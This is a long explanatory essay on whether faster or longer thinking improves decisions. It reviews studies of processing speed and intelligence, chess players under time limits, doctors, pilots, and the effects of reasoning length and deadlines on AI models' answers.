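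However, the models are only weakly linked to individual people. Synchrony in a person's model had a correlation of only 0.13 with how long that person took on the puzzles, so it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in time. Schirner and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.77 between people's reasoning scores and the accuracy of their models. But this correlation compares group averages, which hide most individual differences, and uses one chosen pair of brain regions. Only 19 of the 90 pairs they tried gave a significant correlation with accuracy. They acknowledge that many other mechanisms might explain the same data.

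### Children who keep trying

A simpler explanation for why able people are slow is that they persist longer. Tancoš and colleagues studied 514 Czech schoolchildren, about ten years old on average, who played a computer game with 29 puzzles. In each puzzle, the child had to pick a group of sea creatures strong enough to balance another group, using clues about how strong each kind was. The individual puzzles had no time limit.

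On the moderately hard and very hard puzzles, children of higher ability took longer before giving a *wrong* answer. Children also spent the most time on puzzles that matched their ability and less on those that were far too easy or far too hard for them. Both findings would make sense if children keep working as long as they think they might solve the puzzle. An abler child might solve more of the hard puzzles, so she would spend longer on them even when she fails. A weaker child may see early that she is stuck and guess.

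Goldhammer and colleagues reported in 2014 that the relation between time and success reverses between routine tasks and complex problems. Tancoš and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people who take longer over routine tasks, such as basic reading, tend to do worse, while people who take longer over complex problems tend to do better. Someone who reads a simple sentence slowly is probably struggling with it, but someone who spends a long time on a complex problem may be checking more possibilities. *On the Relationship between P3 Latency and Mental Ability* adds that above a certain difficulty, ability shows up less in how fast people answer and more in how many errors they make.

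### Speeding people up with nicotine

All of this evidence comes from comparing different people. A better test of Jensen's view is to make the same people faster and see whether their scores improve. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues tried this with nicotine patches in *Faster, but not smarter* (2018). Their 47 participants each took the tests with nicotine and with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

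The researchers measured speed with a task in which people memorise a short list and then say whether a given item was on it. They recorded reaction times and the delay before the P3, a peak in the brain's electrical response. *An Investigation of the Slope Parameters of Reaction Times and P3 Latencies* reports that this delay is longer for longer lists, so it seems to reflect mental work as well as sensing.

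| Measure | Change with nicotine | Share of variation due to nicotine (estimate) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Faster | 8% | 0.026 |
| P3 delay | Shorter | 12% | 0.010 |
| Intelligence test score | Not significant | 5% | 0.078 |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that greater speed doesn't cause greater intelligence. They think that some structural feature of the brain probably affects both.

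That conclusion is too strong for the data. The figures in the table come from *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by the same researchers, which doesn't report whether test scores were higher or lower with nicotine. If nicotine had no effect on scores, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Researchers conventionally treat anything above 5% as inconclusive, so the result doesn't show that nicotine had no effect.

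The experiment was also too small to detect an effect of the size Jensen's view would predict. Suppose nicotine raised speed by 0.3 standard deviations, and a 0.4 correlation between speed and intelligence was entirely due to speed causing intelligence. Intelligence scores would then rise by 0.12 standard deviations, or just under two IQ points, which an experiment with 47 people would probably miss. The experiment does count against the idea that a small gain in speed produces a large gain in intelligence.

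Nicotine doesn't change mental speed alone, either. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance*, which combines 41 placebo-controlled studies and covers movement, attention and memory, found benefits. Nicotine's effect on speed may also be small. *The role of the SLC6A3 3' UTR VNTR in nicotine effects*, a study of a gene involved in the brain's dopamine system, found that a large group of healthy non-smokers got slightly faster at simple responses, but a second statistical method didn't support this result.

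### Training people to be quicker

Training could change processing speed for longer than a patch does. Schirner and colleagues say that people who practise speed tasks don't improve on tasks they haven't practised, which they consider an important argument against speed as the cause of intelligence. But *Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed* calls the results of speed training promising and links the training to better everyday functioning and a later onset of dementia.

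A larger trial may help to settle this. *Effects of attentional control demands in processing speed training* (Von Bastian, Reinhartz and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in Britain, Germany and Canada that recruited 476 people aged 18 to 85, of whom 388 finished. Participants had ten training sessions, and researchers tested their reasoning and other abilities before training, straight after it and three months later. The abstract gives no results. All four groups practised speed tasks, but each group's tasks required a different amount of attention, so differences between the groups would be better evidence about attention than about speed.

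The researchers also plan to check whether the people who benefit most are those whose drift in the drift-diffusion model has risen most. This matters because people can get quicker at a task for other reasons. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026), 260 people attempted up to 75 visual puzzles, each with its own hidden rule. As the session went on, they started their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. They had probably got used to the format or begun to hurry, without getting better at finding the rules.

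### Quick people and planning

In *Processing speed enhances model-based over model-free reinforcement learning*, Schad, Jünger and colleagues (2014) used a task that rewards planning. It is closer to everyday choices than an intelligence test because the decisions have a payoff. They analysed data from 27 adults, who made two choices in each round. Players first chose between two grey symbols. One might lead to a green pair of symbols 70% of the time and to a blue pair otherwise, while the other would do the reverse. Players then chose a symbol from whichever pair appeared and won either 20 cents or nothing. Each coloured symbol's chance of winning changed slowly, so players had to keep learning.

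A player might pick the left grey symbol, which usually leads to green, but this time it leads to blue and she wins. If she goes by habit, she will pick left again because it was followed by a win, but if she plans, she will pick right because it is more likely to take her back to blue. Schad and colleagues used players' choices after such surprises to estimate how much each player relied on planning.

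Processing speed was measured by how many digits a person could match to symbols in two minutes. Quicker people relied more on planning (a correlation of 0.42) and won more often (0.38). One plausible reason is that planning takes more work. A habitual player only has to remember how good each grey symbol has been, while a planner has to combine the chances of reaching each pair with the chances of winning once she gets there. A faster thinker can do that work in less time, so planning is more likely to be worth it for her.

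Speed seemed to help only people with good working memory, which the researchers measured by asking them to repeat strings of digits backwards. Among the half with better scores, quicker people planned much more. In the other half, speed made no clear difference. Planning requires keeping several probabilities in mind at once, and calculating faster doesn't help someone who has lost track of them.

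All these results are fragile. With 27 people, the true correlation between speed and winning could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.67. The finding about working memory was significant when Schad and colleagues split the group in half (p = 0.03), but not when they used everyone's actual score (p = 0.12). The digit-matching task may also measure more than speed because, like the reward task, it involves linking symbols to numbers.

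Planning couldn't earn players much in this game anyway. Suppose the best green symbol wins 60% of the time and the best blue one 40%. A player who picks the grey symbol that usually leads to green, and then takes the better symbol in whichever pair appears, wins 54% of the time, compared with 46% if she picks the other grey symbol. The better first choice is worth 1.6 cents per round. Planning would probably have helped players more if a wrong first choice had cost them more.

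### Slower with age, or more careful?

Von Krause and colleagues concluded that mental speed stays high until about age 60. If so, much of the slowing in people's responses before then probably comes from greater caution.

The drift-diffusion model shows why the distinction matters. When drift, noise and threshold all equal 1, the viewer watching moving dots takes an average of 0.76 seconds to decide. Either of two changes could raise that average to 1 second.

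| What changes | Mean decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 s | 11.9% |
| Threshold rises from 1 to 1.2 | 1.00 s | 8.3% |
| Processing slows to 76% of its former speed | 1.00 s | 11.9% |

Timing a viewer's answers wouldn't show which of these two changes had occurred, but the more cautious viewer makes fewer mistakes. She can also lower her threshold again if she needs to answer sooner, while lowering the threshold wouldn't restore the slower viewer's old performance.

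Caution doesn't explain why reasoning scores fall with age, though. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* found that older participants gathered evidence no more slowly than younger ones, and that neither this rate nor the threshold accounted for any of the link between age and reasoning. The delay in the brain's electrical responses did account for part of it, as did the time people spent on everything except the decision itself, such as taking in the problem and making a response. Some kinds of processing therefore seem to slow down along with reasoning. But the same ageing of the brain could cause both, so this doesn't show that speeding up an older person's perception would improve her reasoning.

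### What a time limit measures

Many intelligence tests have a time limit, which can make quick people look like better reasoners than they are. Suppose a test has 20 questions of increasing difficulty. Farah can solve the first 14 and takes one minute on each. Gus can solve the first 16 but takes a minute and a half on each. With no time limit, Gus scores 16 and Farah 14. With a limit of 18 minutes, Farah still scores 14, but Gus only gets through 12.

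Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, quotes a comparison of timed tests to a high jump contest in which every athlete has to start at the lowest bar and stop when time runs out, so the best jumpers can't show how high they can jump. He also notes that timed and untimed versions of the same test usually rank people similarly, so cases like Farah and Gus are probably not the norm.

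A time limit can lower scores even when nobody runs out of time. Gonthier gave people pattern puzzles under three levels of time pressure. Even mild pressure, which left everyone enough time to finish comfortably, made people hurry more than they needed to, starting with the first puzzle. Time pressure lowered accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person down to roughly the 36th percentile of people working without time pressure. Answers given under pressure were less accurate even than unpressured answers that took equally long, so hurrying wasn't the only problem. People under pressure were also less confident and used poorer strategies. The better strategy is to work out what the missing piece must look like instead of trying each answer to see whether it seems to fit.

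A timed test partly measures how people cope with a time limit. More able people cut their time on each puzzle more than others did, but Gonthier didn't find that this distorted the estimates of their ability. Other researchers have found that timed reasoning tests also measure a separate speed factor. Gonthier warns against assuming that this factor is mental speed, because it may partly reflect how people choose to handle time pressure.

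Time limits on intelligence tests could also exaggerate the correlation between processing speed and intelligence, since quick people would do better on both measures. Earlier studies disagreed. One found a slightly higher correlation with untimed tests, and another, with 367 people, found a clearly higher one with timed tests. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023) examined the question in 200 people aged 17 to 30, who took a timed reasoning test and a speed task. In the speed task, they pressed a key as soon as a plus sign appeared in one of the boxes on a screen. They took 263 milliseconds on average with one box, 321 with two and 402 with four.

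Quicker people reasoned better, with a correlation of 0.42. Borter and colleagues estimated the effect of the time limit from the questions that people hadn't reached by the end of each part. After they removed this effect statistically, the correlation fell to 0.32, so the time limit explained some of the link but not most of it. This estimate is rough, because fatigue and learning also affect how people do on later questions.

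Borter and colleagues also separated two kinds of quickness. Basic speed, which affected a person's response times equally with one, two or four boxes, had almost no correlation with reasoning after they allowed for the test's time limit (0.07). It mostly helped people get through more of the test before time ran out. But people who slowed down less as the number of boxes increased tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.48). This fits poorly with the idea that raw neural speed produces intelligence, and better with the idea that good reasoners handle choices more efficiently. Even the four-box version was very easy, though, and the participants had an average IQ of 110, so they want the study repeated with harder tasks and a wider range of ability.

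## Do people decide better when they take more time?

People who think quickly differ from people who think slowly in many other ways, so comparing decisions made by the same person is more informative. Chess suits this well because tournament clocks record how long each move took and a chess engine can rate how good it was.

In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) examined more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 chess games between professionals. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often know by heart, and checked whether each later move was the one Stockfish 17 ranked best. They compared each player's moves only with that player's other moves in the same game.

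In the 1,497 games where each player had at least two hours, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best one. The difference fell to 1.8 points after the researchers adjusted for the time left on the clock, how much searching the position required of the engine, and how much better the best move was than the second best. In a 2022 preprint with a slightly different set of games, Sunde and colleagues had estimated the adjusted difference at 1.6 points.

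In blitz games, where players typically have three minutes each plus two seconds per move, each extra second was associated with a drop of about 0.9 points. This drop per second is far larger than in slower games, but a second is also a large part of the time available for a blitz move. When the researchers sorted the moves in each type of game into ten groups from fastest to slowest, quality fell by similar amounts in slow, rapid and blitz games.

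*Complex decisions* (2026), the announcement from Sunde's university, LMU, has "the faster the better" in its headline. It quotes him as saying that, for decisions of equal measurable difficulty, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". This suggests that the extra thinking causes the worse decisions, which the data can't show.

### Why slow moves can be worse

Suppose a chess grandmaster meets two positions that an engine rates as equally hard. The first reminds her of a game she has studied. After ten seconds she has a 90% chance of having found the best move, and she plays it. The second is unfamiliar. She spends ten minutes on it, which raises her chance from 30% at ten seconds to 50%. Her slow move is much less reliable than her fast one, but it would have been even less reliable if she had hurried.

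Sunde and colleagues favour an explanation like this, in which players take longer when a position seems difficult to them and the engine's measures miss part of that difficulty. Fudenberg and colleagues described this kind of selection effect in their theory of when to stop deliberating.

The researchers tried to measure more directly how hard positions are for people, using Maia, a neural network trained on human games to predict a person's move without searching ahead. Players did better in positions where Maia's choice was close to the best move, which suggests that Maia captures some of what people find easy. But slow moves were still worse after the researchers adjusted for this measure. That isn't surprising, because their version of Maia imitates players rated 1900, while the professionals were all rated at least 2500. Maia also has no record of which positions a particular player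 has studied.

The effect of the time left on the clock also depends on what the researchers hold constant. In the preprint, players with more time left played slightly worse moves, and they took about six seconds longer over a move for every extra minute they had left. Once the researchers controlled for decision time and difficulty, having more time left went with better moves. In the published study, the chance of playing the best move was 2.4 percentage points higher with an extra half hour on the clock.

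The moves in this last comparison took equally long, so it suggests that feeling hurried does harm, not that thinking longer helps. Time pressure itself also hurt performance in Gonthier's pattern puzzles. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020), compared professionals with an engine of roughly human strength. Players did worse relative to the engine when they had less time left, even though their faster decisions were better on average.

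### Giving grandmasters less time

A better test of whether time helps is to compare the same players under different time limits. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared the games of 20 grandmasters who played in both a standard and a blitz tournament in Wijk aan Zee, the Netherlands, in 1998 or 1999. They matched the games so that each player faced the same opponents in both tournaments.

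| | Standard games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Average time allowed per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Moves worse than the engine's choice | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of those mistakes | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss over all moves | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

The last row shows the players' average regret, in units worth roughly one pawn. It was higher in blitz for 18 of the 20 players. The players had 24 times as long in the standard games, and their regret per move was about half as large. If every doubling of time helped equally, each reduced their regret by about 13%.

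A blitz player whose mind ran 24 times faster would have about as much thinking time as in a standard game, so the table gives a rough idea of how much such a speed-up would help her. The comparison is rough because players may also have cared less about the blitz tournament, and they had to spend some of their 7.5 seconds moving the pieces.

Vidulich and Tsang also studied seven world champions in 11 title matches. They had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves and then received more time. The players averaged over six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two on moves 36 to 40. Their average loss per move rose steadily from move 21 to move 40, then dropped sharply over the next five moves, when they slowed down again.

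For most of the game, moves that took less than a minute were better than slower ones, as in Sunde and colleagues' data. Quick moves became much worse just before the 40-move deadline, and they were also worse when a player had five minutes or less left. So the champions could play quickly and well when they chose to, but they played less well when they had to move quickly because they were short of time.

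The longer the players took over a move, the more likely it was to be wrong, but the less they lost when it was. Mistakes among the quick moves lost more than a pawn on average. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that the champions used the extra time on hard positions to avoid serious mistakes. Counting only the best moves would not show this, much as counting correct choices would not show how small Dev's mistakes with suppliers were.

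### Recognising moves or working them out

Researchers agree that grandmasters play worse with less time, but disagree about whether the loss is large. A small loss would suggest that experts mostly recognise good moves instead of working them out.

Chabris and Hearst compared the same grandmasters in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones, according to Gobet's reply to them, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. A blunder generally meant a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. For a player who makes 40 moves a game, the difference is about one extra blunder every 14 rapid games.

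Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial. Gobet replied that cutting the time more than sixfold had raised the number of blunders by only 36.5%, and that he would have expected a larger increase if experts relied mainly on search. He also objected to counting only large mistakes, because he thinks the accumulation of small ones loses more games at the top level.

Vidulich and Tsang's measure includes small mistakes, and their players' losses nearly doubled in blitz, but they also compared time limits that were much further apart. Chabris and Hearst's figures work out to about 11% fewer blunders for each doubling of time, close to the 13% reduction in regret from the Wijk aan Zee games. The two studies don't really conflict, though they count different things, so the similarity may be partly luck.

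The same kind of disagreement arose over Garry Kasparov's games against several strong players at once, which left him much less time per move. Gobet and Simon, in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, described his rated skill as only slightly lower in these games. According to Vidulich and Tsang, his rating fell from 2750 to 2646, and critics pointed out that this would have taken him from first in the world to about 60th. By the usual rating formula, Kasparov at full strength would score about 65% against a player rated 2646. Whether the drop counts as slight depends on what you care about, but it would be enough to lose him a world championship match.

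In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns found that players' ordinary ratings accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in their rankings in five-minute games, and concluded that differences in skill come largely from fast recognition. However, the rankings can stay the same even if everyone plays worse in five-minute games, so this result doesn't measure how much extra time helps any one player.

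### The first move that comes to mind

Moxley and colleagues compared two choices by the same person in the same chess position, which avoided comparing easy positions with hard ones. In the 2012 experiment, as Vidulich and Tsang describe it, players had five minutes to find the best move while thinking aloud. The researchers used a chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the one they finally chose.

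The final moves were better, especially in hard positions, and both groups of players benefited.

| Average rating of players | Kept their first move, easy positions | Kept their first move, hard positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2194 | 73% | 22% |
| 1836 | 50% | 25% |

The stronger players could usually stick with their first idea in easy positions, but in hard ones they changed their minds about as often as the weaker players did. This is good evidence that deliberation improves decisions even for skilled people. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the first move a player mentions aloud may not be the one she would have played if forced to move immediately.

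*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) describes an experiment that asked chess players for a quick choice of move, then for other candidate moves, and then for their best choice. Less skilled players had more trouble with tactical positions, where the consequences come soon, than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. That makes sense if tactics require more calculation. A player can often judge by feel that a knight belongs in the centre, but she has to work out whether a particular exchange loses it.

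### Spending time where it helps

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12 million online chess games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. They found that players thought longer in positions where further thinking was more valuable, and that stronger players matched their time more closely to the value of further thinking.

*Position vs Time*, a player's blog post on Lichess, the site that hosted the games, explains how the researchers measured the value of thinking longer about a position. They had an engine estimate the player's chance of winning after a very shallow search and again after a much deeper one. They treated thinking as more valuable when the two estimates differed more.

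A player can't know in advance what a deeper search will reveal, so the researchers also calculated an *expected* benefit. In one example, one move saves a draw and every other move loses. The engine finds the saving move at once, so its estimate doesn't change with deeper search, but a person who isn't sure which move is right still has good reason to stop and think. The time players spent thinking matched the expected benefit more closely than the actual one.

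Players who use their time well will therefore spend longest on the positions where a first glance is least reliable. If the extra thinking only partly makes up for the difficulty, their slowest moves will also be their worst. So the findings of Russek and colleagues and of Sunde and colleagues are compatible, even though the first seems to be a reason to think longer and the second a reason not to.

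### Doctors told to be quick or careful

Researchers can test doctors' decisions by writing cases with a known diagnosis. In 2014, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues reported an experiment in which 204 resident doctors in Canada each diagnosed 20 such cases on a computer. The researchers told one group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other to be careful and thorough. The careful group took an average of 89 seconds per case and the quick group 69, but both got about 45% of the cases right.

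The group of doctors that slowed down did no better or worse than the other group. In both groups, the doctors took about 17 seconds longer over the cases they got wrong. Taken alone, those times could be mistaken for evidence that slow diagnosis causes mistakes, just as with the chess moves.

The most likely reason is that an extra 20 seconds doesn't help a doctor who lacks the relevant knowledge. But the quick group could still take as long as it felt it needed, and the doctors weren't randomly assigned, because the two groups took part in different years. Stronger time pressure does seem to reduce accuracy. In 2016, ALQahtani and colleagues reported that resident doctors spent about 96 seconds on a case under time pressure and 152 without it, with average accuracy scores of 0.33 and 0.51 out of 1. Part of that difference may have come from the pressure itself rather than the shorter time,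 as it did in Gonthier's experiment.

Experienced surgeons choose when to slow down. Vidulich and Tsang describe research by Moulton and colleagues, who observed that surgeons slowed or stopped during an operation when they reached a difficult part or met something unexpected. Some turned off the music or asked the team to stop talking. They gave the problem more attention as well as more time, so the benefit of slowing down may not come from the extra time alone.

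### Choosing while distracted

One well-known claim is that conscious deliberation makes complex decisions worse. In an experiment reported by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues in 2006, people read about four cars, spent four minutes either thinking about them or solving anagrams, and then chose one. Those who thought about the cars chose better when each car had only four listed features, but those who solved anagrams chose better when each had 12. The researchers suggested that conscious thought can handle only a few features at once, while unconscious thought can weigh many.

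If that were right, more time to deliberate would do the most harm to the decisions that seem to need it most. But the result hasn't held up well. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people and found no advantage for the distracted group. They also reviewed earlier studies and found that the positive results came mainly from small ones.

It is still unclear how much deliberation helps with a choice like this. In the four minutes after reading about the cars, someone learns nothing new about them and may forget some of what she read. Extra time would probably help her more if she could keep the list in front of her.

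### When experts can trust a quick answer

The psychologist Gary Klein argues that experts usually don't need to compare options. In his *recognition-primed decision* model, experts recognise a familiar situation from patterns they have learned through experience, and a suitable action comes to mind. They may imagine carrying it out to check that it will work. Vidulich and Tsang quote Klein as saying that experienced people "rarely engage in the process of choosing among several options".

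Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, spent much of his career documenting how quick judgements go wrong. He and Klein expected to disagree on many points when they compared their views, but they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on whether the environment is regular enough to predict and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. They also agreed that a person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether she is right.

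Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, set similar conditions and add that feedback has to be immediate and accurate. An anaesthetist who gives a drug can soon see what it does to the patient's blood pressure. A manager who hires someone may need a year to find out whether it was a good choice, and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Thinking longer about each applicant doesn't provide that feedback.

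Chess meets these conditions unusually well, which may be why grandmasters can play so well at a few seconds per move. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) provides some evidence from other fields, with two laboratory studies, one on basketball and one on telling whether designer handbags were genuine. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew more about the subject.

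### When time is the limit

More time improves a person's judgement when she has the facts she needs and knows how to use them, but hasn't finished working through them. Extra time would help a grandmaster who has seconds left in a hard position, but not a doctor trying to diagnose a disease she has never heard of.

In an emergency it can be hard to tell which situation someone is in. In 2009, Captain Chesley Sullenberger's plane lost engine power after hitting birds, and he landed it on the Hudson River less than four minutes later. Pilots couldn't practise water landings in their simulators, so he had no stored pattern to rely on, but he still considered several options. If his mind had run twice as fast, he could have done nearly eight minutes' worth of thinking during the descent. But accident investigators later concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival, so more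 thinking wouldn't have led him to a better place to land.

The pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 had about 26,000 flying hours between them, but they didn't recognise that their approach was outside the safety limits, and the plane crashed. Vidulich and Tsang cite researchers who suspect that training built around typical events leaves pilots poorly prepared for unusual ones. A pilot who doesn't notice a problem has no reason to think longer about it, even if she has time.

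Better habits can sometimes help without extra time. Vidulich and Tsang describe a programme that taught experienced fire commanders to ask what they wanted to achieve, what would probably happen and whether the benefit justified the risk. Afterwards, the commanders were more likely to form a plan before acting, yet they responded to unexpected events just as quickly, so a shortage of time wasn't what had stopped them from planning. The researchers measured planning, so we don't know whether the commanders also put out fires more successfully.

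## Do AI models decide better when they reason longer or run faster?

An AI model can start every run in the same state, so an experimenter can give it the same question many times and change only how long it reasons or how fast its computer runs. Repeated tests on people are harder to compare, because a chess player remembers the positions she has already seen and a doctor gets tired.

*Test-time reasoning* is the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. Models generate text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words, so longer reasoning takes more time. A faster model can reason more before a deadline, but this helps only if the extra reasoning improves its decisions.

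### How much extra reasoning helps

In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested 22 models on 820 new problems and ran 11 models at several levels of reasoning effort. They measured ability in logits, and the best setup scored about 3 logits higher than the worst. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 logits from low to high effort. How much this raises the chance of success depends on the problem. If each logit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, a 50% chance would rise to about 72%.

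Five other models gained between 0.62 and 0.88 from the same change, about as much as from switching to a clearly better model. But the benefit depended on the kind of problem.

| Kind of problem | Average gain, low to medium effort | Average gain, medium to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Quantitative | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Following constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

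Longer reasoning helped least on problems that depend on knowing or looking up facts. In one problem, a historian has a letter dated 1955 that includes a ZIP code, but the United States didn't introduce ZIP codes until 1963. A model that doesn't know when ZIP codes began can't work it out by reasoning longer, just as extra time doesn't help a doctor diagnose a disease they have never heard of.

The gains also run out at the top, where GPT 5.4 Pro, one of the strongest models, gained only 0.012 logits from its highest effort level, well within the margin of error. The effort levels are the companies' own labels, not fixed amounts of reasoning, so these figures can't be compared directly with the gain from each doubling of a chess engine's time.

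Some high-effort attempts broke off or returned nothing, and Patel and colleagues treat these as missing rather than wrong. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but a user who needed an answer would count them as failures. GPT 5.4 had enough of these attempts that its plain average score was slightly lower at the highest effort level than at the one below.

### When longer reasoning fails

Longer reasoning doesn't always correct a mistake in what a model sees. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed four chatbots an eye chart made of letter Es and asked which way each E pointed. Switching from "Fast" to "Thinking" mode raised Grok's accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6% and Gemini's from 43.0% to 64.4%, but Claude's only from 76.3% to 78.9%. On a chart where every E pointed up, Claude got none right in Fast mode and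 35% in Thinking mode, mostly because it read them as pointing down.

GPT's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3% in Thinking mode, but this is weak evidence that reasoning made it less accurate. When all 61 Es on a chart pointed the same way, the models usually gave the same answer for all of them, so misreading one chart could add 61 errors. The fall amounts to about 300 extra errors, or about five such charts. The two modes are also product settings that may differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

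Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) made a model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few extra rounds like this tend to raise accuracy, but further rounds lower it, and the model may start to repeat itself. A faster computer would only bring the model to this decline sooner.

One possible cause is that the model starts with a wrong approach and can't recover. Another is that each round adds text that may contradict earlier text, until the model can no longer follow a single line of reasoning. Metel and colleagues tested a remedy on two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. They kept only the question, the first attempt and the shortest of the later revisions in the model's working memory. Accuracy stayed higher and steadier as the number of rounds grew. This suggests that the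 accumulated text causes much of the harm, and that long reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

### Questions that have no answer

Reasoning can also lead a model to give a definite answer when it should answer that the question can't be settled. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) gave seven models 31 questions that he judged to have no determinate answer, such as which two powers will sign the first binding treaty on AI safety. The options always included "Cannot be determined", and he counted only that as correct.

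| Instruction | Share answering "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | 77.1% |
| Reason in up to three steps | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Reason with no limit on length | 62.1% |

Over two-thirds of the fall came at the first step, so whether the models reasoned at all mattered more than how long they reasoned. The last row may not represent the longest reasoning, because in a pilot with one small model, the instruction with no limit produced only about half as many steps as the instruction to use fifteen.

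On 14 questions with definite answers, asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so longer answers weren't riskier in general. Bogdan's explanation is that when a model can't estimate how reliable its own ideas are, each further inference commits it more strongly to a conclusion but adds little information about the world. The driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel also learned nothing new by imagining more traffic, but her choices didn't get worse.

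The effect was clear in three models from the Qwen family, uncertain in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reversed in the smallest model. Bogdan didn't include any models trained to reason at length, so the result may not apply to them. In one of his robustness checks, the overall effect fell slightly short of the certainty he had required in advance.

I also have doubts about the scoring. One of Bogdan's example questions is whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035. Nobody can know, but "no" is a sensible forecast. If a model changes its answer from "cannot be determined" to "no" after reasoning, Bogdan's scoring counts this as a mistake, but a forecaster might call it progress. The results are more worrying for questions about made-up things, because any confident answer to those is an invention.

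### Why short answers are more often right

Metel and colleagues describe three earlier papers in which shorter answers were more accurate on average. Models write more when a problem is harder, and Patel and colleagues found that the number of tokens rises roughly exponentially with difficulty. The shorter answers may therefore have been more accurate because the problems were easier, which is also why professional chess players' quick moves look good. This means we can't conclude from these papers that cutting a model's reasoning short would improve its answers.

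Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem. In *The Virtues of Brevity*, Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) had three models answer each of 400 competition mathematics questions five times. DeepSeek-R1's answers were right 85.0% of the time on average, but its shortest answer to each question was right 89.0% of the time and its longest 78.2%. The other two models showed the same pattern in mathematics. The differences were smaller on programming problems, where one model's shortest answers were no better than average.

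Luck can explain that gap, although the difficulty of the question can't. An attempt that happens to start with a good idea will probably be short and correct, while one that starts badly will be long and often wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues' theory includes the same effect, since an agent stops early when its evidence happens to be strong. Choosing the shortest of several finished answers can therefore work well even if forcing every answer to be short would work badly.

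Training may also encourage models to ramble when they are uncertain. Dinardi and colleagues point out that common training methods divide the reward or penalty for an answer by its length. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, that comes to 0.001 per token for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.0001 for one of 10,000. When a model is likely to be wrong, writing more therefore reduces the penalty per token. This fits their finding that, when two answers to a question were both correct, the longer one usually contained a higher proportion of words like "maybe" and "wait". They didn't retrain a model without the rule to see whether the rambling stopped.

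Judging the effect of reasoning length by how much a model chose to write can mislead. In Bogdan's data, more reasoning seemed to help on the questions with no answer when he compared answers by the number of steps the models actually wrote, but it hurt when he compared them by the length he had assigned at random. Counting paragraphs instead of sentences as steps reversed the apparent benefit.

### Valuable answers that come too late

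None of the tests so far penalised slow answers. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) examines decisions that an AI model might make in an automated laboratory. The model sees a few noisy measurements of a sample, such as a piece of optical fibre, and must decide whether to accept it. Accepting a good sample scores 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting either scores 0, apart from tiny deductions for the work. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample. The samples are simulated, so the researchers could calculate the best decision exactly.

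When time is ignored, letting Claude Haiku 5.5 reason before answering cut its average regret from 0.268 to 0.057. About 70% of the improvement came from reducing one kind of mistake. Without reasoning, the model often asked for more work on a sample it should have accepted, even though the timings in the prompt implied that no time was left. The rest of its regret fell from 0.079 to 0.014. Reasoning effort above the lowest level brought no detectable further gain.

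The advantage of reasoning nearly disappeared when time was short. In a separate test with only "accept" and "reject" as options, reasoning added 0.123 points per decision with a 60-second deadline, but only 0.005 with a 2.1-second one. The median answer took 2.06 seconds with reasoning and 0.88 without, so about half the answers with reasoning missed the shorter deadline.

The researchers had Haiku answer 1,200 new cases with a minute allowed, then checked which answers would have met a 2.1-second deadline. The half that would have been late were worth an average of 0.251 points more than rejecting the sample, compared with 0.051 for the on-time answers. In this mode the model determines how much it reasons, so nearly all the on-time answers contained no reasoning. The answers with the most reasoning were worth 0.526 points more than rejecting the sample, and all of them were late.

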